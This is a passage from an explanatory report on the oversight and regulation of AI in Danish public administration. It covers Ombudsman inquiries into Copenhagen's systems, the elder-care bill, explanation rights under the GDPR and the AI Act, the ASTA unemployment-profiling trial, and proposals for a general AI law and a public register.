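Busse's planned second stage seems never to have taken place. Borgerrådgiveren's *Status på tilsyn af egen drift* (2025), a list from 2 May 2025, does not include it among the investigations under way or planned. It does include a narrower investigation that the office had decided on but not begun, into software that calculates deadlines in children's cases. The annual report for 2025 does not mention a second stage either.

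The Ombudsman has since begun asking about individual systems. In Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Københavns Kommunes digitale byggesagsassistent 2.0 og andre AI-projekter* (2026), he asked Copenhagen about software that drafts decisions in building cases for a caseworker to check. The city had developed a prototype using cases about allotment gardens and expects to finish rolling out the tool in early 2028. The Ombudsman asked what training staff receive about automation bias and how often they follow the drafts. Busse's recommendations had left out similar checks.

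The Ombudsman also asked for an overview of all the city's AI projects and asked what the city had done in response to Busse's investigation. He quoted Busse's finding that rights outside data protection were almost absent from the written guidelines. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Hillerød Kommunes AI-projekter* shows that he had asked a number of municipalities, not only Copenhagen, about their use of AI.

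Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Københavns Kommunes projekt om indhentelse af børne- og straffeattester* (2026) concerns job applicants. A robot finds the hiring cases that require a criminal-record certificate or a child certificate, which shows convictions for sexual offences against children. It orders the certificates from the police and files them. A machine-learning model then reads them and alerts a caseworker if the case needs human review.

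If nobody reads a certificate unless the model flags it, a conviction that the model misses could go unnoticed. The Ombudsman asked how the model chooses which cases to flag and how the city checks the cases that no one handles manually. He also cited a 2023 article from KL, according to which it had worked well for managers to take responsibility so that caseworkers did not feel at fault for the model's mistakes. That may make staff more willing to use the model, but it could also make them less inclined to check it.

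This is probably the system that Busse listed in 2022 as "checking child certificates", or a later version of it. The task is the same, and KL described the model as in use only months after the departments updated their list. But neither Busse nor the Ombudsman says they are the same system. Busse put his entry under casework, not decision support, so it may have been an exception to his general account, in which a caseworker was behind every system.

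The city had eight weeks to answer the letters, until about 11 October 2026. It is unclear whether it has done so.

### An office inside a larger unit

By then Busse's old office, the citizens' advisor, had merged with the whistleblower unit, internal audit and the data protection officer. The merger took effect on 1 January 2026 and created the Independent Control and Advisory Function (Den Uafhængige Kontrol- og Rådgivningsfunktion). Its head, Ingeborg Gade, is a former director of the national appeals board. She opened the annual report for 2025 by assuring readers that Copenhagen still has a citizens' advisor with the same tasks as before.

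Busse sees the change very differently. Olsen quotes him as saying that the city council abolished the advisor as an independent function and then revived it in a "weakened" version. He complained that the council had done this without prior analysis and without involving citizens or employees, and that nobody had been willing to explain or defend the decision. He lost his post in the merger, so he has a personal stake.

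Gade's assurance does not fully answer him. The tasks can stay the same while the advisor loses a separate office and gets a head who also runs internal audit. But the new unit remains independent of the departments it checks, and the merger could help with one of the problems Busse found in 2024, which was that the city's guidelines covered data protection far better than citizens' other rights. The officials responsible for each now work under the same head. The unit's first annual report covers 2025, before the merger, so it is too early to tell whether the advisor's work has suffered.

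## What should the law permit, and what should citizens be told?

Busse criticised the city of Copenhagen for paying too little attention to rights that citizens already had. Parliament decides what the law should let authorities do with AI. In November 2025 the government proposed what the law should allow in elder care, and the Data Ethics Council replied in a letter that Busse signed.

### The elder-care bill

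The proposal goes back to a case from 2023. Copenhagen wanted to use AI to find people who needed training or rehabilitation to avoid losing abilities. Datatilsynet, the data protection authority, concluded that the city could develop the system under existing law but not use it, because the law was not clear enough for something so intrusive. Two partnerships that the ministry for the elderly had set up also recommended clearer legislation. An organisation for older people took part in one of the partnerships, according to Ældre Sagen's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af ældreloven* (2025).

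Under Ældreministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af ældreloven*, the minister could issue rules on AI wherever municipalities needed it for a task in elder care. The minister could also let municipalities use health information that staff had recorded while treating patients. The ministry's examples ranged from turning speech into written notes to predicting who would fall at home, become ill or go back to hospital. The ministry wanted to allow profiling of this kind to support decisions, but not to make them automatically. A caseworker would always have to assess the person individually.

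Dataetisk Råd was not on the ministry's consultation list but replied anyway. In its *høringssvar til høring over udkast til lov om ændring af ældreloven* (2025), the council welcomed a clear legal basis and the exclusion of automatic decisions. It objected mainly to the breadth of the minister's powers, because Parliament would be letting the minister decide how municipalities could use very sensitive data, often for purposes that people had not known about when they gave the information.

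The council described the minister's powers as a substitute for citizens' consent. This is a stronger ethical argument than a legal one, since authorities usually rely on statute rather than consent to process personal data. But it explains why the council wanted parliament to keep some control. The ministry planned to put safeguards in rules the minister would issue later, so parliament would have voted on the powers before seeing the safeguards.

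It is unclear whether the government introduced the bill. The law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but there was an election, and a new government took office in early June, according to B.T.'s *Minister vil gennemføre gammel aftale for at stoppe velfærdskriminalitet* (2026).

### What the council wanted in the law

The council suggested that the minister consult parliament's committees on digitalisation, elder care and legal affairs before issuing rules. This would be a fairly mild check, because the committees could object but might not be able to stop the minister.

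Drawing on its 2025 report on AI in health and welfare, the council also argued that the law should let authorities introduce AI only where they can document a concrete benefit, mainly for citizens or staff. Authorities should weigh that benefit against people's privacy and right to control their own data. Even if the benefit outweighs these, they should define the purpose narrowly and protect the data well.

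Before using a tool that predicts falls, a municipality might have to estimate how many falls the tool would prevent and compare it with simpler options, such as asking home helpers to report anyone who had become unsteady. The municipality would also decide which results would make it end the project, and keep checking after the tool was in use. Without such criteria, a project may continue or stop for arbitrary reasons.

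The council asked for data-ethical impact assessments both when the government drafts the minister's powers and when the minister uses them. Data protection law already requires an impact assessment for some high-risk processing, but the council wanted one that also covered ethical questions. It also wanted clear, documented responsibility for each phase, from development to daily use, and early involvement of care staff, older people and their relatives.

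The council warned only briefly about profiling. A ban on automatic decisions does not stop a profile from influencing a caseworker's decision, so the council called for "robust mechanisms" against bias, stigma, unreasonable differences in treatment and automation bias. It did not say what these mechanisms should be, or repeat its earlier suggestion to test how often people get decisions wrong with and without software.

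### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

The council wants someone to be able to explain what each AI system in health and welfare does, why it is used and what consequences it can have. The explanation should suit the person receiving it.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman receives home care in a municipality that uses a tool to predict falls. The municipality could tell her that the tool compares her care notes with those of people who later fell to estimate her risk. The municipality uses the tool to find people who need training before they get hurt. A high score leads to a visit from a physiotherapist, and a caseworker may also look at the score when deciding how much help she gets.

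She then asks for more help with bathing, and the municipality refuses. It must now also give reasons for the decision in her case, including the main considerations behind its assessment. It might write that she can wash safely with a shower chair, partly because her risk of falling is low. If the risk score influenced the decision, the municipality should be able to explain why it was low. Perhaps her notes contained no falls because she had told nobody about the two she had at home. The reasons would give her a chance to correct this, unlike the general explanation, which could be the same for everyone with home care.

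But the duty to give reasons applies only to a decision that does not give her everything she asked for. If a low score meant that no physiotherapist visited her, she would probably receive no decision and so no reasons. She would at least know from the council's explanation that the tool existed and that a low score could have this effect.

### What EU law adds

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. The court said a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different information would have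 changed the result could help.

In *AI i den offentlige sektor*, an article on Danish law and AI, the legal scholars Küçüksu and Olsen think the ruling matters for public authorities too. They point out that Danish authorities already have to provide much of this explanation under the duty to give reasons. It is harder to say when the EU right applies, because the SCHUFA ruling left unclear how much weight a score must carry before a caseworker's decision counts as automated. If the woman's score was only one of several minor factors, she probably could not use this right.

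The AI Act may help her more. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an authority bases the decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess whether someone is entitled to essential public benefits and services. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not if they profile people.

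Authorities that use high-risk systems will also have to assess beforehand how the systems affect fundamental rights, tell people that they are subject to them, and assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. These duties cover part of what the council wanted in the elder-care bill.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament postponed important parts of the Act in June, according to Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026). The new date for systems in areas such as welfare is 2 December 2027, and people may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then. Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor in early August 2026, so there was no Danish route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

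### A score that caseworkers could not explain

A Danish trial shows how hard it can be to give reasons for a decision when the case file contains a score. ASTA, a tool from the company Schultz, did much the same job as the labour agency's profiling tool. It used 50 variables, such as age, health problems and whether people had agreed to receive text messages, and marked each newly unemployed person green, yellow or red according to their risk of long-term unemployment.

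In *Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige*, Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev (2023) analysed ASTA using an earlier study of the job centre in Lyngby-Taarbæk. That study included observations and 16 interviews, but with only four caseworkers, and ASTA was still a pilot. It therefore shows how a few people experienced the tool, not how well such tools work in general.

The caseworkers could overrule the colour by writing a note, but they rarely looked into how ASTA had weighted the variables, even when they disagreed with it. One said there was no time to go through 50 of them. Some variables seemed misleading. For example, ASTA took account of whether people had updated their online CV when nobody had yet told them to. One caseworker estimated that about 250 out of 300 people came out yellow, which made the tool of little use.

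The caseworkers did not have to give reasons for the colour itself. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues regard it as a step in handling the case, like asking someone for comments, rather than a decision. Yet the colour affected how many resources the job centre was supposed to devote to a person, which is the kind of indirect influence that worried the council.

If a caseworker had used the colour in a decision, they would have had to explain it. Writing that the score was part of an overall assessment would not have been enough. The researchers conclude that the caseworkers could not have explained the colour, because neither they nor the system could show the reasons for it.

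They support this partly with research suggesting that people can keep only about four variables in mind at once. A program could still give a good explanation by showing the few facts that mattered most in one person's case. The researchers themselves accept that a caseworker need not account for every variable, as long as the caseworker can justify the result.

A caseworker who simply followed the colour could create another legal problem. Danish law does not let an authority replace an individual assessment with a fixed rule if parliament has required the assessment. But the researchers found no example of caseworkers trusting ASTA too much. Some distrusted it so much that they did not use it. They may have been right, or they may have judged it by the mix of cases they were used to. They had no good way to tell without information about ASTA's error rate.

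### When unclear law stops useful projects

Schultz withdrew ASTA for a different reason. In May 2022, Datatilsynet found that municipalities had no legal basis for using it. The employment minister's rules covered the labour agency's similar tool, but not ASTA.

Küçüksu and Olsen think this kind of uncertainty has held back useful projects. In the Copenhagen rehabilitation case, the city already had the right to use people's data when staff assessed their needs. Datatilsynet objected to the use of AI, which it thought could draw conclusions far beyond those of a human caseworker. As far as Küçüksu and Olsen can see, it did not find that the city wanted to use irrelevant data. They accept that AI can make a conclusion harder to explain, but criticise Datatilsynet for not examining what this particular system would do.

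This is a serious objection to a cautious approach. An old man may lose the ability to walk because busy staff did not notice in time that he needed training. If software could have detected this, he has been harmed by unclear law that was meant to protect him. Küçüksu and Olsen also describe a domino effect, in which municipalities closed systems for fear of breaking the law, regardless of what the systems did.

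They cite an evaluation of the signature projects, which began between 2020 and 2022. Of 22 completed projects, only 6 went into operation. Legal questions were the second most common difficulty, after problems with data. The projects that went into operation were generally simpler legally and used less sensitive data. The figures do not show how many of the other 16 would have gone into operation under a clearer law. The two scholars also give examples of public AI projects that failed because they cost too much, made too many errors or lacked suitable data.

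Denmark has often created a separate legal basis for each use of AI. For example, one bill was meant to let the student grants agency use AI to assess applications for a disability supplement. Küçüksu and Olsen think this approach is too slow. Laws for whole sectors, such as the elder-care bill, would be better, but a case can fall under two laws, only one of which permits AI.

They prefer one framework law for the whole public sector. It would state where authorities may not use AI and which safeguards they need elsewhere, and ministers could add detailed rules for their own areas. They draw on ideas from Norway and Finland. In April 2025, Norway's government proposed letting authorities automate casework if they meet all the usual legal requirements, though fully automated decisions under Article 22 would still need a special legal basis. Finland allows fully automated decisions only in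 cases without discretion, and only with rule-based systems. Machine learning may support a human decision there, but not replace it.

The council, Küçüksu and Olsen agree that authorities need a clear legal basis, that staff must understand the tools and that some projects should end. They differ mainly over who should control the minister. The two scholars want ministers to consult each other, perhaps through a coordination committee, while the council wants them to consult parliament. The scholars also think each authority is best placed to judge, within the limits of the law, whether AI suits a task. The council would require the authority to document the benefit.

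The AI Act may prevent Danish politicians from adopting some restrictions the council might want. According to Küçüksu and Olsen, member states cannot add their own limits on AI systems unless the act expressly allows them. They think Denmark could still specify when its authorities may switch from manual to AI-supported casework. A requirement to document the benefit might be one such rule, but they do not discuss the council's proposal.

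### What municipalities want to tell people

The government also drafted rules for AI in municipal employment services. KL (2026), the association of Danish municipalities, supported them in a provisional response on 5 January. Its members wanted to use AI to write notes from conversations, interpret between languages, predict long-term unemployment and support decisions. KL's webinar material says the new legal basis covers profiling, case summaries and suggestions for what to offer a person, but not automatic decisions.

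KL objected to the draft's requirement that municipalities document their use of AI. It wanted the government to make clear that this added nothing to existing duties, because extra documentation could be expensive and slow down useful systems. KL also found it "very problematic" that there were no plans for a similar legal basis in the Social Services Act, because many people have cases under both laws. This supports Küçüksu and Olsen's argument against legislating one sector at a time.

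The draft also required municipalities to tell each person clearly when they use AI on that person's data. KL agreed that people should know, but thought the wording could lead to a stream of notices. People might then overlook more important letters, such as a summons to a meeting, and this would be worst for those who already struggle with official post. KL proposed that municipalities instead give general information on their websites or in their ordinary communication.

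The concern is reasonable, but a website would only partly meet the council's standard. People could read there what a tool does, why the municipality uses it and what can follow, but not whether the tool had scored them. A municipality could perhaps explain note-taking software on its website and tell people individually when it has profiled them. That would avoid most of the notices without hiding the use of AI most likely to affect a person's case.

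KL also argued that stricter rules were unnecessary because the caseworker would always be responsible for the decision. The four caseworkers who tried ASTA were responsible too, but they could not find out why it had given someone a particular colour.

### A general law

The government had meanwhile begun work on a law for the whole public sector. According to Küçüksu and Olsen, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) published a draft in February 2026 but had to drop it when the election was called. The agency published a new draft, *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), on 14 September and invited comments until 12 October. Datatilsynet said it would look closely at what had changed since the previous consultation, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*.

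The draft legislation is meant to make it easier for authorities to use AI on citizens' data and to support casework. Critics thought its requirements for how people should keep control were not clear enough. One expert called the draft dangerous and said it "invites unlawful practice" (Computerworld, *Ekspert*, 2026). Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, deputy chair of the Danish Association of Social Workers, has also warned about AI in municipal casework under the new legislation (Computerworld, *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling*, 2026).

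### A register of profiling models

People can ask for an explanation only if they know that an authority uses a system. In 2021 Institut for Menneskerettigheder, the human rights institute, proposed a public register of the profiling models that authorities use. The institute wanted to reconcile authorities' growing interest in AI with citizens' need to trust how authorities use it.

The available information is scattered. In June 2026, Küçüksu and a colleague, Christopher Gyldenkærne, released *Offentlig AI*, a database of public-sector AI. It helps researchers and journalists, but the two cannot require authorities to report their systems. KL says the labour agency must publish when it uses AI to support its employment services, but that requirement covers only one part of the public sector.

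The AI Act will add a European database in which public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems. This may come closest to the institute's proposal, because profiling tools in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk will have to be registered. A tool for identifying children at risk, like the one in Gladsaxe, may fall outside those areas if it does not assess anyone's right to a benefit or service. In that case, families would still depend on the municipality to tell them about it.
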